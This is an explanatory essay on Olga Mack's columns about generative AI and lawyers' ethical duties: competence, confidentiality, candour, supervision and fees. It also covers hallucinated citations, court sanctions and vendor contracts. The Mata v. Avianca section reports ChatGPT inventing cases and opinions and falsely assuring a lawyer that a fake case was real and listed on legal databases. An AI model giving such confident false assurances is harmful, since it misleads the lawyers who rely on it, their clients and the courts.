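# Olga V. Mack on generative AI, professional ethics and lawyer competence

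## Who is Olga Mack, and which professional duties does she write about?

Olga V. Mack is a lawyer, legal technology executive and columnist who has written since 2023 about how lawyers should use generative AI. Her main readers are in-house counsel, the lawyers who work for the organisation they advise. Most of her work on the subject is short opinion writing, not research or legal scholarship. It concerns duties that US lawyers had before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022: to know their tools, keep clients' secrets, check other people's work and tell courts the truth.

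### Career

Mack is an adjunct professor at UC Law SF, a law school in San Francisco. Her faculty page there, *Olga V. Mack*, lists two undergraduate degrees from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2003 and a law degree from Berkeley in 2006. Her early employers included Yahoo, Visa and the law firm Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati, and she was a corporate general counsel (a company's chief lawyer) before moving into management. In September 2019 Parley Pro (2019), which makes software for negotiating and managing contracts, announced that it had appointed her chief executive. By then she was a weekly columnist at the legal news site Above the Law and a fellow at CodeX, Stanford's centre for legal informatics.

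LexisNexis (2022), the legal research company, announced its purchase of Parley Pro on May 9, 2022. Mack moved to LexisNexis with the business as a vice president and stayed until 2024. In April 2025 she became chief executive of TermScout, as LawNext reported in *Olga Mack Named CEO of TermScout* (2025). She also lectures at Berkeley Law on product law, the advice lawyers give while a company designs and sells a product. She was Generative AI Editor of the MIT Computational Law Report by January 2024, when she published *ChatGPT Is Not a Legal Research Tool* (2024).

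Mack has a commercial interest in legal AI. Sellers pay TermScout to certify their contracts as fair. Its software compares a contract with market terms on almost 1,000 points, and TermScout then issues a badge and a report for the seller to show to buyers. She also leads her own early-stage ventures, including an AI mediator for separated parents. She was a LexisNexis vice president in May 2023 when she wrote *A Fresh Look At In-House Counsel's Duty To Understand AI* (2023) for Above the Law. To show how fast the profession was taking up generative AI, the column relied on a LexisNexis survey of 1,176 lawyers, 51% of whom had used it in their work or planned to. The biography under the column disclosed her job. None of this makes her advice wrong, but someone in her position would be unlikely to advise lawyers to stay away from AI, and she does not.

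### What she writes, and for whom

The May 2023 column is typical. It has a handful of headed passages of a few sentences each, cites almost no law, and ends with a question to readers about what they need to know about AI to be effective in their role. Many of the columns from the following year start from something in Mack's own life. Headlines from that period on Above the Law's *Olga V. Mack* author page mention a garden fence (for privacy and confidentiality), a running club (for persuading colleagues to adopt AI), a trip through the world of antiques (for surveying the legal technology market) and a family renovation (for bringing lawyers into AI projects). She has also run a series of pictures titled "Notes to My (Legal) Self", where a post may be only an image and a caption.

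Since about 2024 she has more often built columns around other lawyers. Several from the summer of 2026 have the other lawyer's name in the headline, such as "Matthew Thomas Is Right: Good Legal Judgment Can't Be Automated", which Above the Law published in August. Attribution is a little awkward for these columns because the idea in the headline came from someone else and Mack is endorsing it.

Her longer pieces appear in ACC Docket, the magazine of the Association of Corporate Counsel, the professional body for in-house lawyers. The most useful here is *5 Use Cases for Large Language Models in Legal Departments*, which she wrote with Kassi Burns, a senior attorney at King & Spalding, and published in July 2024. Mack and Burns sort five kinds of legal task by how likely the software is to make something up, and they attach review steps to each. The audience for such guidance has grown quickly.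 In *How in-house counsel are increasingly turning to generative AI*, Victor Li reported a survey by the association in which more than half of in-house respondents were using generative AI in their practice, up from 23% in 2024.

Mack has also written or edited several books. The one closest to this subject is Mack, Noorestani and Onwudiwe's *Legal Operations in the Age of AI and Data* (2024), a 400-page collection. Sean Gordon, a risk and compliance solicitor, gave it three stars out of five in the Law Gazette. He thought it would help fill gaps in a reader's knowledge. But he found that several of its 40-odd short chapters repeated almost the same material, and that a few had no visible link to AI.

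### Why a language model can invent a case

Most of the tools Mack discusses use a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment. The model assigns a probability to every possible option based on the text so far. The software picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Patrick Barone, in *Is saying no to AI saying yes to legal malpractice?*, an article for Michigan lawyers, calls this "an advanced word prediction system".

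A US case citation follows a regular pattern of two party names, a volume number, the abbreviation of a series of law reports, a page, a court and a year. A model that has processed many thousands of citations can produce one that looks right even if no case appears at that volume and page, because predicting the text doesn't involve looking up the case. Lawyers call this a hallucinated citation. They also use the term when a model cites a real case but makes up a quotation or a holding. These errors are harder to catch because the citation leads to a real decision.

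Mack and Burns recommend retrieval-augmented generation as a partial remedy. The software first fetches documents from a chosen library and gives them to the model along with the question. The model can then draw on real cases, but it still writes its own account of them and can get them wrong.

### The rules, and one brief

Each US state disciplines its own lawyers under its own rules. Nearly all of those rules follow the Model Rules, a code of conduct from the American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary national body. The Model Rules bind nobody until a state adopts them, and states make changes when they do. The ABA's ethics committee also publishes opinions on how the Model Rules apply to new situations, which are advisory but often followed by courts and state bars. The committee issued its first opinion on generative AI, Formal Opinion 512, on July 29, 2024. The opinion goes through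 lawyers' existing duties and explains what a lawyer who uses these tools must do to meet each one, without creating new duties.

Mack has not always distinguished between these layers. In the May 2023 column, she wrote that ABA Resolution 112 "requires" lawyers to address the ethical and legal issues AI raises. The 2019 resolution only urges them to, and no lawyer can be disciplined for ignoring an ABA resolution. The enforceable duties are in the states' versions of the rules.

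Suppose a lawyer at a firm has to oppose a motion to dismiss a client's contract claim and asks a chatbot to draft the brief and supply supporting cases.

**Competence (Rule 1.1)** applies before the lawyer types anything. It requires the knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation that the matter reasonably needs. Since 2012, a comment to the rule has added that lawyers should keep up with "the benefits and risks associated with relevant technology", which is known as the duty of technological competence. Barone cites a LexisNexis count of 40 states, plus the District of Columbia, that have adopted the comment or an equivalent. New Hampshire's narrower version covers only the readily determinable benefits and risks of technology the lawyer uses.

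Under Formal Opinion 512, a lawyer need not become an AI expert but must reasonably understand what the particular tool can and cannot do, and must keep that understanding current. How much checking the output needs depends on the tool and the task. In the committee's example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts and found it accurate may rely on its summaries of the rest without reading every contract. Testing a sample is not enough for a brief full of case citations, where someone has to read the cases.

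**Confidentiality (Rule 1.6)** becomes relevant when the lawyer describes the dispute to the chatbot. A lawyer may not reveal information relating to a client's matter unless the client gives informed consent, the representation impliedly authorises it or an exception applies. The lawyer must also make reasonable efforts to prevent accidental disclosure. The committee was strictest about what it called self-learning tools, which may draw on one user's input when they answer another. The lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering client information into such a tool. A standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough, and the lawyer must explain the risks and alternatives to the client. For any tool, the lawyer should read the terms of use and privacy policy or consult someone who has.

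Our lawyer could avoid much of this by asking about the law in general terms and leaving out the client's facts. Andrew Perlman, who was chief reporter of the ABA commission behind the 2012 technology amendments, suggests this as one option in *The Legal Ethics of Generative AI*. Another option is to use a version of the product whose provider agrees not to read the prompts or train on them.

**Communication (Rule 1.4)** bears on whether a lawyer must tell the client about using AI. The rule requires a lawyer to "reasonably consult with the client about the means" of reaching the client's goals, but it is not clear that a drafting tool counts as "means" any more than a word processor does. The committee said the answer depends largely on the facts, but that a lawyer must disclose the use of AI if the client asks, if the client's terms for outside lawyers require it, or if the output will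 influence a significant decision in the case. Perlman was more cautious, advising lawyers for now to consult the client before using generative AI for anything beyond autocompleting simple text. He predicted that the need would fade as the tools became ordinary. Mack's readers are often on the client's side of this question. When a company hires an outside firm, its in-house counsel speak for the client and can write terms that require the firm to disclose its use of AI.

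**Candour to the court (Rule 3.3)** requires that a lawyer not knowingly make a false statement of law or fact to a court. The lawyer must also correct any material false statement already made and disclose controlling authority that goes directly against the client. Under Formal Opinion 512, before filing a brief drafted with a chatbot, the lawyer has to review its citations and analysis, fix any misstatements, add controlling cases the draft left out, and find out whether the court has its own rule on disclosing AI use. A lawyer who files an invented case without checking it may not know that it is false, so the clearer breach at that point is of the duty of competence. Once the other side or the judge reports that the case cannot be found, the lawyer can no longer claim not to know and must correct the statement. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the best-known example, a federal judge in New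 York sanctioned lawyers over fictitious citations from ChatGPT.

**Supervision (Rules 5.1 and 5.3)** is a duty of partners and other managers. Rule 5.1 requires them to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm's lawyers follow the rules, and Rule 5.3 does the same for staff and outside help. The committee read both rules as calling for a clear firm policy on permitted uses of generative AI and for training in the tools and their risks. The chatbot's seller counts as outside help, and a comment to Rule 5.3 lists factors for lawyers to weigh, including the nature of the service and the terms that protect client information. If a junior associate wrote the brief, the partner who let it go out unchecked may have broken Rule 5.1.

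The last duty concerns **fees (Rule 1.5)**, which must not be unreasonable. A lawyer who charges by the hour may bill for the time spent instructing the chatbot and reviewing its draft, but not for the hours the draft would have taken by hand. The lawyer generally may not charge a client for learning to use a tool that will serve other clients too. A flat fee can also become unreasonable if the software has done nearly all the work. LLRX's *Artificial Intelligence, ABA Formal Opinion 512 And Access To Justice* is otherwise fairly favorable to the opinion but says the committee "misfires" on fees. In a 2025 report that Barone quotes, the State Bar of Michigan suggested that a lawyer who fails to use AI that materially cuts the cost of the work could arguably be charging an unreasonable fee. If the ABA opinion and the Michigan report are both right, a lawyer who bills by the hour may have to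 use such AI and pass the whole saving on to the client.

Mack covers these duties unevenly. Her headlines are often about understanding the technology, managing its use within a legal department and protecting information. One column discusses another risk, that software sold to the public will practise law without a licence. Her headlines rarely mention fees or notice to clients. Much of this unevenness is probably because she writes for in-house counsel, who draw a salary, have one client and seldom sign briefs.

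## What does Mack say about invented citations and competence?

Mack has written little about invented citations. In a headline, she told lawyers not to use ChatGPT for legal research, and she has argued at more length that competent lawyers must understand AI and should not let fear of it govern their decisions. Her first column on the duty to understand AI appeared in May 2023, the same month the best-known case of invented citations became news.

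### Mata v. Avianca

The case was a personal injury claim against the airline Avianca, which asked a federal court in New York to dismiss it. Steven Schwartz, of the firm Levidow, Levidow & Oberman, used ChatGPT to research the brief opposing dismissal. He later explained that the firm's limited research subscription made federal precedents hard to access. Damien Charlotin's online database of court decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists at least six nonexistent decisions in the brief, with made-up quotations.

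Avianca's lawyers could not find the cases, and the judge ordered copies. Schwartz had at some point asked ChatGPT whether one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was real. Lat (2023), in *Judicial Notice (05.27.23)*, takes ChatGPT's answer from an appendix to Schwartz's affidavit. It said that the case was real and could be found on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial legal databases. Searching either database would have settled the matter, but asking ChatGPT could not, because it generates an answer about a case in the same way as it generates the case. The lawyers who had cited the cases stood by their citations and filed supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also produced and which contained more false citations.

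On June 22, 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel held the two lawyers and their firm jointly liable for a $5,000 fine. He also made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. Castel found bad faith, pointing to "acts of conscious avoidance and false and misleading statements to the Court". He faulted the lawyers for failing to check what they filed, and still more for defending it once challenged, but not for using ChatGPT in itself.

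Lawyers at large firms were also at risk from invented citations. Lat relayed an account of a large-firm partner who had received memos with fake citations from at least two associates.

### What Mack wrote

Mack's most direct statement on the subject is the headline "ChatGPT Is Not a Legal Research Tool", from January 2024. The post contains only her biography, so it is probably one of her picture posts, like *The Paper Jam* (2024). Another Above the Law writer, Nicole Black, explained the reasoning in a June 2023 column with a similar title, *Do NOT, I Repeat, Do NOT Use ChatGPT For Legal Research*. She warned that chatbots would supply false citations and then, on request, the full text of the nonexistent cases. This had happened to the lawyers in *Mata*.

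Also in January 2024, Mack published *Avoid A Reactionary, Band-Aid Approach To AI In Law* on Above the Law. The column opens with two lawyers who were avoiding AI, one because it seemed too technical. The other had no time to learn and thought the ethical problems and potential errors were "insurmountable right now". Mack replied that lawyers could reduce the risks with proper oversight, and that fear leads to hasty patches that miss the real problems. Under the heading "AI Is A Tool To Supervise, Not Fear", she wrote that lawyers have to supervise AI's use and work with other professionals to judge its effects, but need not learn to engineer it. She also called scepticism an asset, because a cautious lawyer examines what a tool can and cannot do before adopting it.

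Mack's evidence that lawyers were too hesitant came from surveys. In one survey of 165 in-house legal professionals in the US, 64% had not used AI for legal tasks and only 25% had received any training in it. The 64% figure is out of date, since more than half of in-house lawyers in the later survey that Li reported were using generative AI. The low rate of training was more worrying for competence.

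The two January pieces seem to conflict. In the column, Mack listed legal research first among the tasks where AI "can vastly improve accuracy and efficiency". The likeliest explanation is that she thought lawyers could use products built for them for research, but not a general chatbot. LexisNexis, where she worked until 2024, sells such products. She did not state this distinction in the column, which mentions neither *Mata* nor any other instance of invented citations.

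Mack argues most fully for technical understanding in *Bridging The Gap*, another Above the Law column. The column is undated, but its biography lists her as chief executive of TermScout, so she published it in April 2025 or later. She compared a lawyer who only wants to know whether an AI system is legal to a pilot who does not care how the engines work. She wrote that her readers need "dual fluency" in AI and law. In practice, that means being able to follow a conversation about training data, a model's design and how engineers test its performance.

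This column is about a different job from legal research, though. Mack was addressing in-house lawyers whose companies build AI products, and her examples of failure are a hiring tool that came to prefer one gender and an art generator trained on copyrighted pictures. A lawyer could learn everything she recommends there and still file a brief without opening the cases it cites. Her advice is indirectly relevant to invented citations, because someone who knows that a language model predicts text has a reason to distrust a citation that merely looks right.

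*Contract Literacy Is The Missing Link In AI Readiness, Says Linsey Krolik* (September 2025), a column also on Above the Law, mentions hallucinations as one of several questions that legal teams ask too early. The column advises them to ask first what material they are giving the AI. That is reasonable advice for contract work, where the company already has the documents, but it is less useful to someone looking for precedents, who does not yet have the cases. Mack's most practical guidance on made-up content is still the 2024 ACC Docket article with Kassi Burns, which matched review steps to particular tasks.

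Together, the columns support a fairly modest standard of competence. Lawyers should know roughly how the tools work and where they fail, and should neither avoid them nor trust them blindly. Formal Opinion 512 sets much the same standard, but Mack insists more strongly than the opinion does that reluctance to use the tools is itself a problem.

### How common are invented citations?

Charlotin's database held 2,334 decisions by November 23, 2026, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, an ABA Journal profile. It had 1,455 in mid-May. Charlotin includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, plus a few where AI use was only alleged. The database doesn't include fake citations that nobody noticed, and its total doesn't give an error rate because nobody knows how many briefs lawyers and litigants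 write with AI.

Many of the people in the database are not lawyers. In October, Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 885 entries involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers among the 1,492 US entries. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by mid-October.

The number of new cases per quarter now seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He mostly credits better models and tools, and told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered". Some of the decline may disappear as he finds more decisions. In the spring he estimated about 350 to 400 cases a quarter in Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, and the first-quarter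 count is now well above that. Two falls between completed quarters are too few to be sure of a lasting decline.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, researchers at Princeton, are less sure that the models deserve the credit. For *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, they gave about 100 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT and checked the more than 8,000 resulting citations against Westlaw and CourtListener, a free case database. Early versions of GPT-4o had a much lower rate of hallucinated citations than the GPT-3.5 models, but the rate then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, a statistically significant increase.

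That rate is far too high for a lawyer who does not check. The responses averaged about ten citations each. If the errors were independent, a GPT-5.1 draft with ten citations would have roughly even odds of containing at least one false citation. But the experiment covered only free models, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.1, so it is weak evidence about the models law firms pay for today.

*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which Dahl and colleagues found higher hallucination rates, 58% for GPT-4 and 88% for Llama 2, on questions about federal cases. They asked about the content of cases, while the Princeton group examined citations in drafts, so the difference between 58% and 6.57% does not measure progress.

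Products for lawyers have the problem too, so a lawyer who took from Mack's headline only that ChatGPT is the wrong tool could still end up in the database. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes error rates of 17% to 33% for legal research systems that use retrieval-augmented generation, from a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues. Those systems have changed since, but court decisions from 2026 suggest that lawyers still need to check the output. In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel, and the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". Among the 117 US lawyer entries that name a tool, Vaquill found about 57 with ChatGPT or another GPT model and roughly 30 to 40 with a product sold to lawyers.

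Software can now catch many of these errors. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) describes the Princeton group's test set, which consists of 1,000 excerpts from real appellate briefs with errors planted in them and 300 statements of case holdings written by language models. Of its 4,499 citations, 1,107 are faulty. When GPT-5 could search legal databases and the web, it found every nonexistent case and 97.1% of those where the case name and the reference did not match. It did less well where the case was real but the brief misquoted it (82.6%) or misdescribed it (84.0%). It caught only 18.2% of wrong page references. Liu and colleagues attribute this low rate to free databases that lack the official page numbers.

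A wholly invented case is now the easiest error to find. A lawyer who files one in late 2026 has skipped a check that a machine could have done. Catching a real case that does not support the argument still takes a careful human reader.

### Does understanding the tool prevent the error?

Mack's view of competence assumes that lawyers who understand AI will use it more safely. The evidence for that is mixed, and one case counts against it. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a lawyer who led the AI subcommittee at his firm, which had an AI policy and had trained over 200 of its staff. He almost certainly knew that language models make things up, but he filed a brief with quotations that did not appear in the cases he cited. When the error came to light, he submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. The court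 spared the firm and ordered him to pay $2,500 himself.

An experiment at Boston University points to the same conclusion. Scientific American reported that the researchers warned students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex maths, then had them use it for both kinds of task. The warned students were significantly more likely to check the summaries, but not the maths. Some said they already trusted AI with maths, and others said they had little time to check because of the time limit, which the researchers had set to imitate real deadlines. "Our findings suggest that awareness alone isn't enough," wrote Chi B. Vu, one of the researchers. Lawyers may well be more careful than these students, who had no client or judge to answer to, but they also work to deadlines.

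The bibliography of *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) includes an experiment with a similar result. A warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but did not reduce the influence of specific false statements on their reasoning. Money and feedback work somewhat better. Researchers at the Wharton School paid participants for correct answers and told them after each item how they had done. Both measures made people defer less to faulty AI, but neither eliminated the problem.

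These results count against the idea that training is enough. Mack has not quite claimed that, and she also asks for oversight procedures. But in her columns she writes much more about fluency than about who opens each case before a filing goes out, and that check seems to matter more for citations.

The evidence favours people who are wary of AI more than Mack's January column does. In a study co-authored by Sophie Nightingale of Lancaster University, people classified images using guidance that was right only half the time. Among those who believed the guidance came from AI, people with positive attitudes to it did worse than people with less favourable ones. This finding fits well with Mack's remark that scepticism is an asset, but less well with her encouragement of people who are hesitant about AI, unless they also get into the habit of checking its output as they become more enthusiastic.

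Mack turned to Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, for evidence of generative AI's benefits. She wrote about him in a February 2025 column, which the site Xira reposted as *Empirical Evidence On The Impact Of AI In Law* (2025). Schwarcz's team had law students draft memos, contracts and complaints with GPT-4. Mack reported a 30% to 50% improvement in efficiency "without sacrificing quality". Less experienced people gained the most, while stronger performers could do worse because they relied on the software too much.

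Her column omits the number of students, how the team graded the work and how often it contained false citations, so a reader cannot tell whether lawyers would still save time if they checked every source. GPT-4 is also long out of date. Despite the headline number, Schwarcz warned of "falling asleep at the wheel" and told lawyers always to verify the output. He also said that "writing is thinking", meaning that a lawyer who skips the first draft may skip part of the analysis. Mack passed on these warnings but ended with his advice to start experimenting.

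### Do the rules allow it, and what are courts doing?

Andrew Perlman argues that the Model Rules do not prevent lawyers from using generative AI carefully. He was an early enthusiast who used ChatGPT to generate most of *The Implications of ChatGPT for Legal Services and Society* (2023), his article in Harvard's The Practice, in about an hour from his prompts. Even in that article, he acknowledged many regulatory and ethical issues. Cathy Gellis, a lawyer who writes about technology, doubts that lawyers' current use complies with the rules.

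Perlman and Gellis could both be right, because Perlman's claim is about careful use and Gellis's is about what lawyers actually do. The 587 US entries involving lawyers show that some lawyers don't use generative AI carefully, but they don't show what share. Mack's view is much closer to Perlman's. Her emphasis on supervision answers Gellis in principle, but it only works if lawyers do the supervising.

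Judges have mostly accepted that lawyers will use AI and have focused on checking and honesty. In June, AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) covered a case in which the judge wrote that "ignorance of the risks of AI usage is no longer an excuse", fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but still granted part of his motion. The judge's view of the lawyer's responsibility is close to Mack's position on competence.

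Penalties vary with how lawyers behave after someone spots the problem, as they did in *Mata*. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, in February 2026, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have fined her less if she had been more forthcoming. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, in June, the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practice before it for six months. It also said that prompt disclosure might have reduced the sanction. Among US lawyer entries with a dollar figure, Vaquill put the median at $3,000 and the largest, from an Oregon case, at more than $110,000. These amounts include both fines and awards of the other side's fees.

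Courts disagree about whether they need new rules. Florida amended its court rules in May 2026 to require filings to include verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", as quoted by UNC Law Library. The Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule for AI and decided against one. Florida's wording has the advantage of covering any false citation, including a wrong reference to a real case, whatever software the lawyer used. But a signature does not prove that anyone read the cases, and a lawyer willing to defend fake opinions to Judge Castel would presumably have signed a certificate too.

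Judges can also miss invented citations. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out a trial court's order in a divorce dispute because it relied on cases that appeared not to exist. One side's lawyer had drafted the order for the judge to sign. The opposing side and the judge are the usual safeguards against such citations, but neither caught them before the ruling. Liu and colleagues suggest that courts screen filings automatically when they arrive, warn people without lawyers about hallucinations, and give them free tools for checking.

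Mack has said little to or about courts. None of the 2024 headlines on Mack's author page concerns judges, filings or sanctions, and the columns on fear and fluency do not mention certification rules.

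## How does Mack think lawyers should protect client information and supervise AI use?

In her 2024 advice on client information, Mack gave legal teams six steps for governing their own use of AI. In June 2026 she argued that the important decisions are mostly in the contracts with AI vendors. The later advice is more useful. The six steps don't cover when a client has to consent, and the bodies that advise US lawyers disagree on that question.

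### The MIT task force

The MIT Task Force on Responsible Use of Generative AI for Law produced an early list of lawyers' duties in using generative AI. Dazza Greenwood chaired it, according to The Legal Tech Lab's *MIT's Task Force on Responsible Use of Generative AI for Law*, and the research arm of law.MIT.edu convened it. Mack was an editor at the MIT Computational Law Report, the publication connected with it.

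Version 0.2 of the list, dated June 2, 2023, appeared about three weeks before the sanctions in *Mata*. It had seven duties: confidentiality, fiduciary care, client notice and consent, competence, fiduciary loyalty, compliance with regulation and respect for third parties' rights, and accountability and supervision. (A fiduciary is someone who must act in another person's interests, as a lawyer must for a client.)

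The task force offered this as a draft. In a statement reproduced in AI Ethics' *MIT Task Force on Responsible Use of Generative AI for Law*, it said it was publishing the principles early "not because we believe they are complete or perfect" but to draw in more views. It invited people to an online forum that August and planned to continue jointly with Stanford's CodeX, according to eDiscovery Today's *MIT Task Force Proposes Principles for Generative AI in Legal* (2023). It was least sure about the duty concerning consent. In a note to that duty, it conceded that consent "may not always be required" and asked for feedback on whether and when it should be.

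In the task force's examples, a lawyer breaks the duty of confidentiality by typing a client's secrets into a service whose terms let the provider share them or train on them. The lawyer can comply by adequately anonymising the prompt, or "possibly" by relying on contractual and other safeguards, including the client's consent.

The Minnesota State Bar Association's *Implications of Large Language Models (LLMs) on the Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2024) says that the draft helped shape guidance from the State Bar of California and from Argentina, and that the working group saw no need to write its own list. The reviewer at AI Ethics welcomed the draft but objected that loyalty to the client leaves out the lawyer's duty to the court, and wanted more practising lawyers on the task force.

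In later observations in Peer to Peer (2023), the magazine of the legal technology association ILTA, the task force said supervision should involve more than reading a tool's output. It called for detailed measures of success and for feedback from everyone who uses the system, from senior lawyers to paralegals. It did not say which measures firms should use.

### The garden fence

Mack's most direct advice on confidentiality is a short 2024 column, Above the Law's *The Garden Fence Dilemma*. She recalls wondering how high to build a fence. A low one would give no privacy, and a high one might block the sun or put off the neighbours. Legal teams face a similar choice, she argues, between the benefits of AI and the need to protect client confidences and obey privacy law. She recommends six steps:

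1. Write clear policies on what the team may and may not do with AI.
2. Review regularly whether the tools still comply with changing legal standards.
3. Put robust measures in place to protect client data.
4. Train the team on privacy and confidentiality.
5. Audit the tools for weaknesses, and fix any that turn up.
6. Tell clients how AI applications use their data.

It is hard to disagree with any of this, partly because it is so general. The third step restates the goal more than it offers a way to reach it. Mack compares both the compliance reviews and the audits to checking a fence, and it is not obvious how a team would do one without the other. She also does not distinguish public chatbots from products that a firm has vetted. According to NY Daily Record (2024), the New York City Bar's ethics committee drew a distinction that August between closed systems, which work from a firm's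 own protected databases, and systems like ChatGPT that share what users enter with third parties.

Mack's fence comparison fits the duty to prevent accidental disclosure better than the duty not to reveal client information deliberately. A tool's usefulness does not entitle a lawyer to reveal a client's information deliberately. Preventing accidental disclosure does involve a trade-off, because the lawyer need only make reasonable efforts. A guide from the Illinois ARDC, the agency that regulates lawyers in that state, lists factors a lawyer could use to decide how strong the safeguards should be: how sensitive the information is, how likely a leak is without more safeguards, what those safeguards would cost, how hard they are to put in place, and how much they would interfere with the lawyer's work.

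Mack's sixth step requires more of lawyers than Formal Opinion 512 does, since the opinion makes disclosure depend largely on the facts. But the step only requires lawyers to tell clients about a tool, not to ask permission to use it. The training step will probably help less than she hopes, given that students in the experiment still failed to check ChatGPT's maths after being warned. That makes the audits more important, but she writes only two sentences about them.

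### From policies to contracts

In *AI Governance Isn’t Failing. It’s Just In The Wrong Place*, Mack (2026) argued that most talk of AI governance concerns policies and statements of principle, while organisations make the real decisions in contracts. She wrote that policies "describe what should happen" and contracts "define what actually happens."

She listed four things that a contract with an AI vendor settles:

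- who may use the customer's data to train models
- who is responsible for what the system produces
- what evidence the vendor must give about how the system behaves
- when the customer may suspend or end access

Mack says companies began to depend on AI faster than regulators, insurers or their own internal processes could respond, and contracts filled the gap. Early AI clauses were broad and aspirational. Newer ones deal separately with training, the customer's inputs and the AI's outputs. Audit rights are becoming "event-based", which presumably means the customer can inspect after a particular event, such as a security breach.

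She considers training rights the most important and most misunderstood part of these agreements. *Contracting for AI Model Training* (2026), an article by the US law firm Venable, helps explain why. Software contracts have long let vendors use customer data for the "improvement" of their services. With an AI product, that word may allow the vendor to train a model on the data. Venable says that models "typically" memorise training data, which is too strong, since they can reproduce only some of it. Even so, a law firm would not want to risk a model reproducing its clients' information.

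This mostly extends Mack's 2024 advice. A contract that bars training is one of the "robust measures" she had left undefined, and a right to audit the vendor makes her fifth step possible for software that the firm doesn't run itself. But the emphasis changed, since her six steps began with policies and didn't include contracts.

Mack plays down policies too much. A contract binds the vendor, but only an enforced policy will stop an associate from pasting a memo into a personal chatbot account. If the vendor breaks its promises or suffers a breach, the contract gives the customer a claim only after the information has got out. A large company may have the bargaining power to negotiate an audit right, but a three-lawyer firm will usually have to accept the vendor's standard terms or go elsewhere.

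Mack also has a stake in the argument as TermScout's chief executive, and in another column she refers readers to a TermScout report on how AI is changing the allocation of intellectual property risk. Four days after her June column, National Law Review's *AI Governance Is Not Just a Policy Problem* (2026) made the same case with nearly the same list of contract terms, so it adds little independent support. Neither piece measures how often contracts, as opposed to policies, change what happens to data.

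### A client's draft agreement

Suppose a law firm is negotiating a supply agreement for a manufacturer and wants to put the client's draft into a contract-review tool. The tool runs on the vendor's computers, so the draft leaves the firm. The vendor may then send the text to another company whose language model it uses.

Mack's 2024 steps give the team a starting point. The team should be able to learn from the firm's policy whether the tool is approved and for what kind of document, and from past reviews and audits whether anyone has checked it lately. The data protection step suggests removing whatever the tool doesn't need. In a contract, the team can delete the client's name, but the products, volumes and prices may still identify the client, and nobody can usefully review a pricing clause without the price.

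The team therefore depends on the vendor's terms, and Mack's 2026 list has good questions to ask about them. These include whether the vendor may train on the draft, perhaps under a clause about improving the service, what proof of security it will give, and whether the firm can suspend use at once if something goes wrong. The clause on responsibility for outputs matters less to the client than it may seem, because if the tool misses a bad indemnity clause, the firm still answers to the client for the advice, even though the vendor might owe the firm money.

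In a column on replacing standard clauses with tailored ones, Mack wrote that a customer can have the control it needs "even when the core technology comes from outside your organization". That control is easier to arrange with one outside company than with two. The firm in this example has no contract with the model's developer, so it needs the vendor to promise that the developer has accepted the same limits.

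Whether a legal team needs client consent to use generative AI tools depends on whose guidance it follows. Formal Opinion 512 requires informed consent for self-learning tools, but not always for others. The New York State Bar Association's 2024 task force was stricter. According to Legal Tech Monitor (2024), it advised lawyers to obtain consent to use generative AI tools and to make sure that providers keep each client's data separate. Legal Dive quotes the task force's report as saying that the duty to protect client data "remains unchanged" whether the lawyer informs the client or gets formal consent.

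The Illinois ARDC guide sorts decisions about AI use by type of information and grade of tool. In its sample decisions, a lawyer concludes that confidential information can never go into a public tool, but that business and enterprise products have enough safeguards to process it. The guide advises lawyers to get informed consent before putting client information into a public tool, even with identifying details removed. It also warns that they still have to investigate the tool if the client consents. This is the most practical approach because it gives the team decisions to look up, though the guide's are only examples and each firm has to make its own.

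Asking the client takes only an email, so the team should probably ask even where the ABA opinion would allow it to proceed without asking. But the client's consent may not be enough, because the draft may contain the other side's prices or technical details, which the client has promised to keep secret. The Illinois guide also treats information under that kind of promise as confidential, but Mack's six steps deal only with the client's own data.

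Consent is simpler for Mack's in-house readers, because they can usually ask a colleague with authority to approve the use. This may explain why she writes so little about it.

### New York's 2026 guidelines

The most recent guidance from a large bar association is the New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its House of Delegates approved on October 31. The 96-page document contains 20 advisory guidelines.

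The guidelines split the subject into more parts than Mack does. One covers communication, disclosure and consent, two cover confidentiality, and another covers AI that records, transcribes or summarises conversations. Mack's six steps do not mention these tools, which are a common way for client information to leave a firm.

Five guidelines deal with supervision. The first three cover the responsibilities of one group each: firms and managers, lawyers who directly supervise others, and subordinate lawyers. The fourth covers nonlawyers, vendors and automated systems together, and the fifth covers AI agents. The commentary on supervision takes up about twelve pages, compared with three for confidentiality.

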